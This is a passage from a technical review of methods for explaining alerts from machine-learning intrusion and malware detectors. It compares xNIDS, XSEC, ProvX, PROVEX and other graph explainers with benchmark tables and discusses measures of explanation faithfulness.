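where $m$ is the number of altered copies, $y$ contains the detector's outputs, $\hat y$ the linear model's predictions, and $\beta_q$ the coefficients of group $q$, which has $p_q$ features. The second term can drop a whole group at once, and the third can drop single features within a group.

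Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS on four network detectors. They neutralised up to ten of each explanation's top-ranked features and measured how well the detector's original result held up. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, so a lower number means the chosen features mattered more.

| Detector | xNIDS | LRP | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.316 | 0.409 | 0.509 | 0.643 | 0.830 |
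| ODDS | 0.325 | 0.427 | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.856 |
| RNN-IDS | 0.430 | 0.507 | 0.770 | 0.593 | 0.525 |
| AE-IDS | 0.331 | 0.438 | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.748 |

LEMNA was designed to improve on LIME for security, but it did worse than LIME on three of the four detectors. This may be because it groups neighbouring features. In a list of network features, TCP and UDP can be adjacent even though a packet never uses both. LRP came second in every row. It traces the output back through the network's layers and needs no removals, but it does need access to the network's internals.

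Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same alarm. The botnet tutorial in *SoK* shows the results of three methods for what appears to be a single flow. SHAP ranked the connection state first, LIME the source port, and LEMNA a field that marks the traffic's priority. SHAP and LIME also differed on direction, with the source and destination ports pushing the output opposite ways in SHAP's results and the same way in LIME's. *SoK* notes that LEMNA was not tuned for this kind of data and could be expected to do better.

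*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a newer framework that aims to align explanations with what analysts know about their field. That should make the explanations easier to use, but an explanation can match an analyst's knowledge without reflecting how the detector works.

### The price in queries

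Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values require the detector's output for every subset of the inputs. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes that both are hard to compute in general. The table compares the number of queries needed for a computer that contacted 200 servers, not counting the one query for the full input.

| Method | Queries | For 200 servers |
|---|---|---|
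| occlusion | $n$ | 200 |
| greedy search, four removals | $4n - 6$ | 794 |
| LIME or LEMNA | chosen in advance | 500 in Guo and colleagues' tests |
| Shapley values from ten random orders | $10n$ | 2,000 |
| exact Shapley or Banzhaf values | $2^n$ | about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ |

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute, but the estimates then depend on which orders are drawn. In the three-domain example, B sets off the alarm in one of the six orders. If ten orders are drawn at random, the probability that none of them is that order is $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16%, and B would then appear not to matter. Drawing more orders reduces this risk but increases the computation in proportion.

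Grouping saves queries when only a few inputs matter. TracLLM's approach would work for servers as well as for passages. With 200 inputs, five groups kept in each round, and five random orders per round, it takes about 290 queries, compared with 1,000 for scoring each input individually with five orders.

For language models, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate all leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the text. To get every estimate within an error of about $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

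$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs. Instead of deleting words, the method measures how the output responds when it turns many words down slightly and at random, and works out the individual effects from these responses. Each run costs more than an ordinary query and requires the model's internals. The guarantee also depends on the model being "stable", which roughly means that interactions among many words have little effect. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Their method makes leave-one-out faster, but even exact leave-one-out scores are close to zero when the evidence is redundant.

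One can also do most of the computation in advance by training an explainer, a second network that learns to predict importance scores from many examples. Each explanation then takes a single run of that network. The predictions are least reliable for alarms unlike those in the explainer's training data, such as alarms raised by new kinds of attack. Another option is to build a detector that produces an explanation along with its verdict.

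### A detector that explains itself

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built such a detector, called XSEC, and compared it with nine other explanation methods on five security data sets. During training, XSEC learns ten typical patterns, or prototypes, for each class, and a mask for each prototype that selects a few features. It classifies a new input as follows:

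1. It applies every mask to the input, which leaves a small group of features for each prototype.
2. It turns each group into a vector and measures how close this is to the prototype.
3. It computes the verdict from these similarities alone.
4. For the explanation, it takes the most similar prototypes of the predicted class, usually three, and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity.

If $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$ and $m_j$ is that prototype's mask, with 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest, the importance scores are

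$$w = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 3} s_j\, m_j.$$

This method removes none of the input, and the explanation takes almost no computation beyond the verdict. But the masks stay fixed after training. Choosing three of a class's ten prototypes allows at most 120 combinations of masks, however varied the attacks are.

The data sets covered malicious PDF files, phishing websites, network intrusions, families of Windows malware and types of network attack. Shreekumar and colleagues used three tests that Guo and colleagues had devised for LEMNA, each of which changes an input according to the features an explanation ranks highest:

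- The deduction test gives those features random values. The classification should change.
- The synthetic test keeps those features and gives all the others random values. The classification should stay the same.
- The augmentation test copies those features into an input from another class. That input should then get the original classification.

The first two tests correspond roughly to counterfactual and sufficient sets, except that they replace features with random values instead of removing them. XSEC did best in the synthetic test on the PDF, network intrusion and network attack data, and in the augmentation test on network intrusions. Occlusion did best in the deduction test, as one might expect, since it measures how the output changes when a feature is removed. XSEC consistently did better than LIME and SHAP.

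The researchers also timed how long each method took to explain the whole test set, one input at a time, on a laptop. The table gives the average of three runs, in seconds. Saliency maps, in the second column, use the gradient of the network's output and don't remove any parts of the input. LEMNA does not support data with more than two classes.

| Data set | XSEC | Saliency maps | Occlusion | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
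|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 3.4 | 0.7 | 75 | 194 | 402 | 2,297 |
| Phishing websites | 1.4 | 0.7 | 20 | 18 | 43 | 517 |
| Network intrusions | 4.6 | 1.5 | 42 | 40 | 294 | 1,061 |
| Windows malware families | 6.6 | 1.5 | 112 | 357 | 1,872 | – |
| Network attack types | 5.2 | 2.4 | 54 | 28 | 171 | – |

The PDF test set had about 2,000 files, so occlusion took 0.04 seconds per file, LIME 0.1, SHAP 0.2 and LEMNA 1.1. Explaining the 134,000 alerts that the supercomputing centre received on its busiest days would take an hour and a half with occlusion and 43 hours with LEMNA. xNIDS was even slower, taking 7,200 seconds for the network intrusions, or nearly two seconds per flow. All of these times are short for an analyst who explains only the alerts they open, so they matter mainly to a SOC that wants an explanation attached to every alert.

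The differences between runs are more worrying. Shreekumar and colleagues ran each method twice on the same inputs with different random numbers and counted how many of the top ten features the two explanations shared. The last column shows the overlap expected between two random lists.

| Data set | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
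| Phishing websites | 5.6 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Network intrusions | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Windows malware families | 1.9 | 2.3 | – | 1.0 |

On the PDF files, LIME's two lists had hardly more in common than two random lists would. If only two or three features mattered for a typical file, the rest of the top ten would have been features with scores near zero, whose order is mostly chance. That would make the result less alarming, but an analyst who receives ten features can't tell which of them matter. Occlusion, saliency maps and XSEC involve no randomness and gave the same list both times. A repeatable list can still be wrong, though, since occlusion would give A, B and C zero importance for the first detector's verdict in every run.

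Shreekumar and colleagues were comparing their own method, XSEC, with its competitors, which is a reason for some caution about the results. They recommend choosing XSEC's final settings partly by how short its explanations are and how well they do in the feature tests, while for the other methods they used published code where it was available. The timings are less open to this concern, and saliency maps were faster than XSEC on every data set.

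XSEC also cannot explain a SOC's existing detector, so the SOC would have to replace that detector and lose some accuracy. On the phishing data, XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites, compared with 3.1% for the best ordinary network. On the PDF files, the rates were 0.7% and zero. When attacks are rare, most alerts are false alarms, so doubling the false alarm rate could easily create more work than the explanations save.

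Explanations of different detectors are hard to compare, as one published example shows. In the network intrusion data, most benign flows had a minimum "time to live" of 31, while malicious flows often had higher values such as 254. Time to live limits how many routers a packet may pass through, and its value depends on the sender's settings and the route. XSEC ranked this feature among the top three for one benign and one malicious flow, while LIME ranked it 10th and 31st, and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as a strength of XSEC, because the feature separates the two classes well. But LIME and SHAP were explaining a different network, which may have relied on other features, so their lower rankings may be correct. The feature also contributed to a false alarm, in which XSEC flagged a benign flow as malicious and ranked its time to live of 254 high among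 the reasons.

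## How are the responsible events found when the input is a graph?

The log of a single computer can contain thousands of events, and a greedy search that removes them one at a time soon becomes slow. Most explainers for graph neural networks (GNNs) therefore give every edge a weight and use the network's gradient to adjust all the weights at once. The final weights show which edges belong in the explanation.

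### From a log to a verdict

An operating system can record each time a process starts another process, reads or writes a file, or opens a network connection. In a provenance graph, each of these events is an edge with a time stamp.

Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, studied an attack that included these three events:

| Event | Edge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| the web server nginx starts a shell | nginx → bash | run commands |
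| the shell writes a library | bash → /tmp/lib.so | stay on the machine |
| the shell contacts an outside address | bash → 78.205.235.65:80 | send data out |

The attack took place on 6 April 2018, during an exercise run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Shells, new files and outgoing connections are all common on a server, but they are much more suspicious in this order, because a web server that only delivers pages has little reason to start a shell.

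A GNN can detect the connection between the events by passing messages along the edges. In the first layer, the node for bash receives a message from nginx. In the second, the library and the outside address receive messages from bash that include information about nginx. After two layers, the network can distinguish a library written by a web server's shell from one written by an administrator's shell. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained detectors with two such layers in *PROVX*. These detectors average the vectors of all the nodes and pass the result to a small classifier, which returns the probability that the graph contains part of an attack.

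### Giving every edge a weight

A graph with 1,000 edges has $2^{1000}$ possible sets of edges to delete, or about $10^{301}$. A gradient can't guide the search through them directly, because an edge is either present or absent and there is no slightly smaller deletion to try. An edge mask solves this by allowing any weight between 0 and 1. Write $A$ for the table of the graph's edges, with 1 where an edge exists and 0 elsewhere. The detector then receives

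$$\tilde{A} = A \odot \sigma(M),$$

where $M$ contains one adjustable number per edge, $\sigma$ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.

An edge with a weight of 0.5 passes on half its message. The detector can still compute an output for such a graph, even though no log contains half an event. For a graph with 1,000 edges, one forward and backward pass shows how the output would respond to a small change in each edge's weight, whereas a greedy search needs 1,000 queries to choose its first removal. However, the explainer needs access to the network's internals to do this. Whether lowering a weight imitates deleting the edge or only suppresses its message also depends on the software.

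GNNExplainer uses a mask to find edges that keep the verdict. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, give its objective as

$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big),$$

where $y$ is the original verdict and $X$ describes the nodes. Keeping the whole graph would usually satisfy this objective, so an explainer also needs a penalty for keeping many edges, or a limit on how many it reports.

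A counterfactual mask does the opposite. It lowers the probability of the original verdict while keeping the change to the graph small:

$$\min_M \; \alpha\, P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + (1-\alpha)\, D(M),$$

where $D$ measures how much the mask changes the graph and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims.

The two objectives can lead to very different explanations of the same alarm. Suppose a detector computes

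$$\text{score} = a + b + c - 2.2,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights of the three events in the small attack, and flags the graph if the score is above 0. With all three events the score is 0.8, and with any two it is −0.2. Keeping the verdict requires all three events, but changing it requires deleting only one. GNNExplainer should therefore return the whole attack, and a counterfactual mask should return a single event.

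We still have to turn the weights into a set of edges, and this step can go wrong. Suppose the penalty for lowering an edge's weight to $w$ is $-\ln w$, as in Wu and colleagues' measure, apart from scaling. Lowering all three weights to 0.73 brings the score to −0.01, with a total penalty of 0.94. Lowering one weight to 0.19 and leaving the others at 1 gives the same score, but the penalty is 1.66. The first mask has the smaller penalty, but it only weakens each edge a little. Rounding its weights to the nearest whole number keeps all three edges, so the alarm stays on.

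Many explainers avoid rounding by ranking the edges and taking a fixed number from the top. In the example, deleting the top edge would clear the alarm, but all three edges have the same weight, so the analyst would be shown one of the three events at random. The only way to know that a set of edges changes the verdict is to delete them completely and run the detector again.

The top edges may also be scattered across the graph. Shokouhinejad and colleagues propose starting with the most important edge and repeatedly adding the most important one that touches those already chosen. They tested this on malware by keeping only the chosen edges and checking whether the detector still classified the programs correctly. For GNNExplainer, the connected selection nearly doubled the detector's accuracy when it kept less than 90% of the edges. Part of the gain may be because the detector had learned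 from connected graphs and handled them better.

### ProvX and the events to delete

Wu and colleagues built ProvX to find counterfactual sets in provenance graphs. It explains each flagged graph separately:

1. It starts with a random mask and adjusts it over 200 rounds to lower the probability of "malicious" without changing the graph much.
2. After 60% of the rounds, it records the current weights. From then on, it penalises any change to edges whose recorded weight was below 0.05 or above 0.95.
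3. It ranks the edges by how far their weights have fallen and takes the top $K$, normally ten, as the explanation.

Wu and colleagues call step 2 staged solidification. If $w_i$ is the current weight of edge $i$, $s_i$ its recorded weight and $I$ the set of edges that were nearly settled, the complete loss from then on is

$$\alpha\, P(\text{malicious}) + (1-\alpha)\, D + \gamma \sum_{i \in I} (w_i - s_i)^2.$$

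The last term stops nearly settled edges from drifting back, and ProvX performed markedly worse without it. But it does not help with an edge whose weight is 0.73, so the problem in the small example remains. The best $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the detector. With higher values, ProvX altered the graphs more but changed fewer verdicts with its ten edges.

The data came from two DARPA programmes. OpTC covers about 1,000 computers, and Cadets, Theia and Trace are three sets of recordings from Transparent Computing, which also produced the nginx attack. Wu and colleagues split the graphs into smaller ones by grouping closely connected nodes, and trained three types of GNN to classify them. For each flagged graph, whether or not the flag was correct, they removed the ten edges ProvX had selected and checked whether the verdict became benign. The table shows how often it did.

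| Detector | OpTC | Cadets | Theia | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.6% | 39.4% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GAT | 59.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 77.0% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 57.5% |

The abstract's average of 51.59% covers only OpTC; the average over all 12 combinations is 45.7%. ProvX presents its explanations as edges without which the detector would not have reported an attack, but on average, removing them changed the verdict slightly less than half the time. Removing 20 edges instead of 10 raised the figure for GraphSAGE on OpTC to 81.9%. However, a longer list is less useful and, as Wu and colleagues note, deleting a large part of a graph would change almost any verdict.

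ProvX also randomises the nodes that the chosen edges connect, so that the many other edges around them don't hide the effect. A change of verdict may therefore come partly from the altered nodes.

Wu and colleagues compared ProvX with six other explainers on OpTC. The six include GNNExplainer, PGExplainer (which trains a second network to predict masks) and SubgraphX (which searches for important subgraphs using Shapley values). ProvX changed more verdicts than any of them, beating their average by 8%, 16% and 34% for the three detectors. This is partly because only ProvX was designed to change the verdict. The comparison has no random baseline, so we don't know how many verdicts would have changed if ten edges had been removed at random.

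ProvX loses almost all of its advantage over the other explainers when the aim is to find the attack itself. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing the ten edges each explainer picked with the attack steps that experts had marked in the OpTC dataset.

| Detector | Explainer | Graphs with at least one attack edge found | Share of the ten edges that belong to the attack | Share of the attack edges found |
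|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ProvX | 84.0% | 10.1% | 75.7% |
| GCN | GNNExplainer | 84.0% | 10.3% | 74.9% |
| GAT | ProvX | 91.5% | 12.9% | 81.7% |
| GAT | GNNExplainer | 87.6% | 11.3% | 78.5% |
| GraphSAGE | ProvX | 90.3% | 13.1% | 70.4% |
| GraphSAGE | GNNExplainer | 91.1% | 12.5% | 70.0% |

Only about one of the ten edges belonged to the attack, but that was most of what there was to find, since the OpTC graphs apparently contained just one or two marked edges each. An analyst would have to look through nine other edges to find it, although some of those may have mattered to the detector.

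On the other three data sets, 88% to 100% of the ten edges belonged to the attack, but they covered only 10% to 16% of the attack's edges. These figures imply very roughly 60 to 100 attack edges per graph. Wu and colleagues attribute this to hubs such as web servers, which have many connections. If most edges in a graph belong to the attack, ten edges picked at random would also mostly belong to it, so the high percentages are weak evidence that ProvX picks the right edges.

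In one example from Theia, an attacker broke in through Firefox and installed programs named "clean" and "profile". Deleting three groups of events, including a shell's contact with a malicious address, left the verdict unchanged. Deleting the interactions among "clean", "profile" and two other programs changed it to benign. The explanation therefore leaves out the malicious address, which an investigator would want to know about.

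Training the masks took 733 seconds for GCN, 994 for GraphSAGE and 1,196 for GAT on a computer without a graphics processor, and needed about 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Wu and colleagues don't say whether these times are for one alert or the whole test set. If they are for one alert, a single machine could explain at most 118 alerts a day with GCN and 72 with GAT.

ProvX can also explain a wrong "benign" verdict when an attacker has added harmless-looking activity as camouflage, because removing that activity makes the verdict malicious again. Wu and colleagues camouflaged attacks in this way, used ProvX to find the added activity, and retrained the detector on the camouflaged graphs and on the same graphs with the camouflage removed. The detector's accuracy on such attacks rose by 20.1% and its recall, the share of attacks it caught, by 22.2%. All the camouflage came from one published method,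 so an attacker who used another might still evade the detector.

### PROVEX and the shell started by a web server

PROVEX is a different system with a confusingly similar name. Dhanuka and Rastogi built it on KAIROS, a detector that learns what normally happens on a computer and looks for departures from it. KAIROS works as follows:

1. For each new event, it updates a summary of what the two nodes have done so far.
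2. It uses these summaries to predict the type of the event, such as reading, writing or starting a program.
3. It measures how wrong the prediction was. If the network gave the true type a probability of $p$, the usual measure is $-\ln p$.
4. It adds up these errors in windows of 15 minutes, links suspicious windows that involve the same processes or files, and raises an alert if the total is high enough.

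During the attack on the web server, 10,833 of 118,635 events had an error above 5.016. If the error was measured in the usual way, the network gave the true type of each of these events a probability below about 0.7%.

KAIROS also returns a smaller graph of the suspected attack, but it does not show why the events in that graph were surprising. Investigating such output can take a lot of work. *ORTHRUS* identifies this work as a main reason companies hesitate to adopt provenance detectors, despite their near-perfect accuracy in research papers.

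PROVEX explains the most surprising events with three methods:

- GraphMask learns a mask that preserves the event's error with as few edges as possible. It takes one to two seconds per event.
- GNNExplainer examines the events around each suspicious process or file, and takes two to three seconds.
- VA-TGExplainer, which Dhanuka and Rastogi adapted themselves, learns an average weight and a spread for each edge instead of a single weight. It takes three to five seconds.

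PROVEX adds a third method, VA-TGExplainer, because ordinary masks were unstable. Small differences in the starting weights could change which edges were selected, especially when the graph contained redundant evidence. If either of two edges is enough to make an event surprising, an ordinary mask may select one arbitrarily, while VA-TGExplainer can give both a medium weight. The spread of each weight would show an analyst how uncertain it is, but PROVEX does not yet include the spread in its reports.

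All three methods look for edges that preserve the detector's output. Dhanuka and Rastogi checked GraphMask's ranking by removing single edges and rerunning KAIROS, which tests for counterfactual sets.

| Edge removed | Fall in anomaly score | Alert afterwards | GraphMask weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| web server starts the shell | 78% | ended | 0.85 |
| shell writes the library | 52% | ended | 0.79 |
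| shell contacts the outside address | 41% | ended | 0.72 |
| sshd → log | 3% | still on | 0.12 |
| cron → tmp | 1% | still on | 0.08 |

Removing the shell's start event lowered the score most, but removing any one of the three attack edges ended the alert, so each is a counterfactual set on its own. A 41% fall in the score ended the alert but a 3% fall did not, so the threshold must have been between 59% and 97% of the original score.

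The three drops in score add up to 171%, so the effects overlap. Removing the event that starts the shell removes that event's error and also changes the history KAIROS uses to predict what the shell does next. The score could have risen because nothing now launches the shell, but it fell.

The ranking agrees with the test for all five edges. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the two low-ranked edges belong to a login service and a task scheduler that had nothing to do with the attack. A harder test would have removed low-ranked edges of the same shell to see whether GraphMask had ranked any important ones too low. The size of the largest fall is also puzzling, since thousands of other events had high errors, and Dhanuka and Rastogi don't explain how the test's score combines those errors.

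The test covered one attack on one computer, from a 2018 exercise. In *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise the field's existing data sets for outdated attack techniques, short time spans and incomplete attack chains.

PROVEX also explained some false alarms. After the attack, KAIROS flagged harmless but rare maintenance work, and the explanations correctly identified the unusual events it had reacted to. A reader who recognised the maintenance work could have seen that KAIROS was oversensitive.

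### Imitating the detector

One can also explain a graph detector without removing any events. In *Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features*, Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees to reproduce a GNN's verdicts. Their system, ProvExplainer, gives the trees general measurements of each graph, such as how many connections a node has and how often its neighbours are connected to each other. It also gives them a list of small patterns that distinguish malicious graphs from benign ones, such as a process that writes a file which several other processes then read.

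ProvExplainer explains an alarm by the measurements and patterns that led a decision tree to the same verdict as the detector. An analyst may find such a pattern more meaningful than ten separate edges. The method needs no access to the detector's internals, and its trees agreed with the detector in 95% of cases.

But the explanation describes the tree rather than the detector. Two models can agree on 95% of verdicts for different reasons. For example, if malicious graphs in the data always had both a certain pattern and a certain file name, one model could use only the pattern and the other only the name. Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately leave out names and other text, partly because attackers can change them easily, so their trees cannot show that a detector relied on a file name. One could test for this by changing the name and running the detector again.

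### Different explainers, different events

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared explanations of one attack from the Trace recordings. In that attack, an employee followed a link in a fraudulent email, and Firefox downloaded a malicious program that copied itself and read sensitive files.

| Explainer | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | the download and preparation of the program | later use of shared libraries and cache files |
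| PGExplainer | a harmless application finder, xfce4-appfinder | the main malicious events |
| SubgraphX | Firefox starting many malicious copies | the writing of the program to disk and the access to sensitive files |

PGExplainer may have been right to select the application finder, although Mukherjee and colleagues count this as a mistake. A DARPA script had started that program to simulate ordinary office work, so the detector could have learned to associate it with the recordings that contained attacks. PGExplainer would then have found a real flaw in the detector. Removing the application finder's events and running the detector again would show whether they had influenced the verdict.

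In *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues describe the same difficulty for graphs of network traffic, where each explainer has its own way of finding important structures and nothing shows which result is correct. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because an alarm can have several minimal sets of responsible events, and because sets that are enough to keep the verdict differ from sets whose removal changes it.

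Shokouhinejad and colleagues compared five explainers on 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs. Their graphs show a program's code instead of a computer's history. Each node is a block of instructions, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The detector was right in 94.7% of cases, though always answering "malicious" would have been right in about 81%.

One study kept between 5% and 95% of each graph's edges, choosing those an explainer ranked highest, and measured how often the detector was still right. Three gradient-based methods did best: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency maps. PGExplainer came fourth and GNNExplainer last. In another study, which used OpTC data, GNNExplainer found attack edges about as well as ProvX, while GradCAM, which also uses gradients, did much worse with two of the three detectors. The studies used different data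 and addressed different questions, so neither ranking shows which explainer would be best for another detector.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues also made 20 altered versions of each graph by removing a few nodes or edges at random. If the verdict and the network's internal summary of the graph stayed almost the same, they explained the altered version too. The leading methods' fidelity scores, which measure how the output changes when the chosen edges are kept or removed, were fairly stable. The chosen edges may still have changed, because different sets of edges can have the same fidelity, just as {A, B} and {A, C} both cleared the alarm in the detector with three domains.

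As a remedy, they combined the rankings of the two best methods. If both gave an edge a similar rank, the combined ranking kept one of the two ranks. Otherwise, it used the rank from the more accurate method. This improved the detector's accuracy on the selected edges at every size, but only modestly over Integrated Gradients alone. They do not report how many edges the five explainers had in common, which would show directly how much an analyst's explanation depends on the method.

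### Keeping the altered graph realistic

As with other kinds of removal, deleting edges can produce a graph unlike any the detector was trained on, which makes a change of verdict hard to interpret. Galli and colleagues warn that deletion may break up the structure of an attack that many machines carry out together. Chen, He and colleagues designed a method that tries to keep the altered graph realistic (*Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*).

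The method, ICExplainer, generates this graph with a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use:

1. It switches edges on and off at random, in many small steps, until the original graph is almost pure noise.
2. It trains a second network to reconstruct a graph from the noisy versions, with the help of a summary of the original.
3. During this training, it also rewards graphs that the detector puts in a different class.
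4. It obtains a probability for every possible edge and draws a new graph from these probabilities.

Step 4 can restore most of the original edges, leave some out and add others. Chen and colleagues tested the method on three collections of synthetic graphs and on MUTAG, a collection of molecules. The table shows the results for MUTAG. The last column measures how much the altered graphs differ from the originals in how many neighbours the nodes have, how closely the neighbours connect and how the graph is arranged overall.

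| Method | Verdict changed | Share of the graph changed | Difference from the original graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 16.7% | 20.7% | 0.301 |
| CF² | 76.0% | 45.9% | 0.277 |
| D4Explainer | 68.4% | 10.4% | 0.231 |
| ProxyExplainer | 37.0% | 8.7% | 0.168 |
| ICExplainer | 84.3% | 4.9% | 0.163 |

ICExplainer changed the most verdicts with the smallest changes to the graphs. The comparison with GNNExplainer is somewhat unfair, because GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve a verdict, while Chen and colleagues deleted its top edges to get a counterfactual. ICExplainer's graphs were hardly more realistic than ProxyExplainer's by this measure.

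None of these data came from security, and the measure would miss many of the ways a provenance graph can be impossible. For example, a graph in which a shell writes a file before anything has started the shell could still have normal neighbour counts and clusters. An explainer for provenance graphs would also have to follow rules about the timing of events and about which kinds of node can act on which others.

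Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, add edges for a different reason. They observe that attackers and explainers both try to change a GNN's output, but attackers often add edges while explainers usually delete them. Their method combines deletions with additions taken from known attacks on GNNs. *ATEX-CF* describes the added edges as missing but plausible relations that deletion alone would overlook.

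Additions make the search much larger because usually only a small fraction of the possible connections exist. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 999,000 possible directed connections between different nodes, even before counting the different types of event.

It is also less clear what an added edge should mean to an investigator. A deleted edge stands for something that happened, which the analyst can look up in the log. An added edge stands for something that, according to the log, did not happen. There are at least three ways to read it:

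- It may show what was missing, such as contact with an antivirus update server that malware has blocked. Deletion can't reveal this, but adding the contact and getting a benign verdict would.
- It may show a weakness in the detector. If the verdict on the nginx attack became benign once the shell had also read a few ordinary system files, an attacker could easily do that. The developer should fix this, but it reveals nothing about the incident.
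- It may have no useful meaning, because the event could never have happened.

The first reading gives the analyst something to check. Suppose the verdict would have been benign if an administrator had logged in shortly before the shell started. The analyst can ask the administrators or check another log to find out whether there was an unrecorded login. Wu and colleagues assume that the log is complete, which would rule this out.

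## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful to the detector?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector computed. Counterfactual sets have the strongest claim to faithfulness because whoever produced one removed exactly the inputs in it, ran the detector again and got a different verdict. Anyone with access to the detector can repeat that test, whereas an importance score, such as 0.4, can't be checked this way.

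But the changed verdict holds only for the kind of removal used. With the detector of network scans, replacing the reply count with its mean changed the verdict, but replacing it with zero did not. The analyst's choice of replacement would therefore have determined whether the alarm appeared to depend on the reply count.

The set may also be one of several equally correct sets. Martens and Provost treat finding one smallest explanation and finding all minimal explanations as separate goals.

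A changed verdict does not show how the network reached its score. Suppose all the requests to one server have very long addresses and are made at night. One detector flags long addresses, and another flags requests made at night. Removing the server clears the alarm in both cases, so both detectors get the same explanation, even though they would give different verdicts on a request with a long address at noon.

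### Four measures of faithfulness

Most explainers return a ranking or a list of edge weights without showing that removing anything changes the verdict. Comparing their results with what experts believe happened, as Wu and colleagues did with the marked attack steps, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out that people create such reference explanations from their own understanding of the data, which may not match the model's decision process. For example, the botnet detector relied on port numbers, so an expert would probably reject a faithful explanation of it.

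The alternative is to change the input according to the explanation and measure how the output responds. Write $N$ for all the inputs, $f(S)$ for the detector's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and $E$ for the explanation. One can remove the explanation, or keep it and remove everything else:

$$\text{removal} = f(N) - f(N \setminus E), \qquad \text{retention loss} = f(N) - f(E).$$

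A good explanation identifies inputs that the detector's output depends on and that are nearly enough to produce that output on their own. Removing them changes the output a lot (a high removal value), and keeping only them changes it little (a low retention loss).

For a ranking, one can remove the inputs one after another, starting with the most important, and plot the output as a deletion curve. If $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ inputs out of $n$, the area under the curve is

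$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(N \setminus T_{k-1}) + f(N \setminus T_k)}{2}.$$

A small area means that the output fell quickly. Faithfulness correlation also takes the size of the importance scores $w_i$ into account. It removes many sets $S$ of the same size and compares the fall in the output with the total importance of the removed inputs:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(f(N) - f(N \setminus S),\; \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big).$$

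These measures can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four inputs that shows this. Suppose the inputs are the servers P, Q, R and S, and the detector gives these scores:

| Servers present | Score |
|---|---|
| all four | 20 |
| all but P | 8 |
| all but Q | 17 |
| all but R | 18 |
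| all but S | 19 |
| P and Q | 1 |
| Q and R | 7 |
| R and S | 6 |
| P and S | 5 |
| one or none | 0 |

The next table compares three explanations of the score of 20. For the removal value and retention loss, the explanation is the top two servers. The correlation uses sets of one server.

| Importance of P, Q, R, S | Top two | Removal (higher is better) | Retention loss (lower is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
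|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | P, Q | 14 | 19 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Q, R | 15 | 13 | 8 | −0.10 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | R, S | 19 | 14 | 7.25 | −0.36 |

Each explanation ranks first on at least one measure. The scores in the first row are the decreases caused by removing each server alone, so they correlate perfectly with those decreases. But P and Q add only 1 point without the other two servers, so this explanation has the worst retention loss. Removing either R or S alone hardly changes the detector's score, but removing both lowers it by 19.

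Many studies count changed verdicts instead of measuring scores. Zheng and colleagues give the removal measure in this form as

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i) = y_i\big) - \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i \setminus E_i) = y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ now stands for the verdict, $m$ is the number of cases, $y_i$ is the correct class of case $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This formula has an odd consequence for security. If removing the explanation clears a true alarm, the case counts as $1 - 0 = 1$. If it clears a false alarm, the detector was wrong before and is right afterwards, so the case counts as $0 - 1 = -1$. A perfectly good counterfactual set for a false alarm thus lowers the explainer's average. Comparing the new verdict with the detector's original one, instead of the correct class, avoids the problem.

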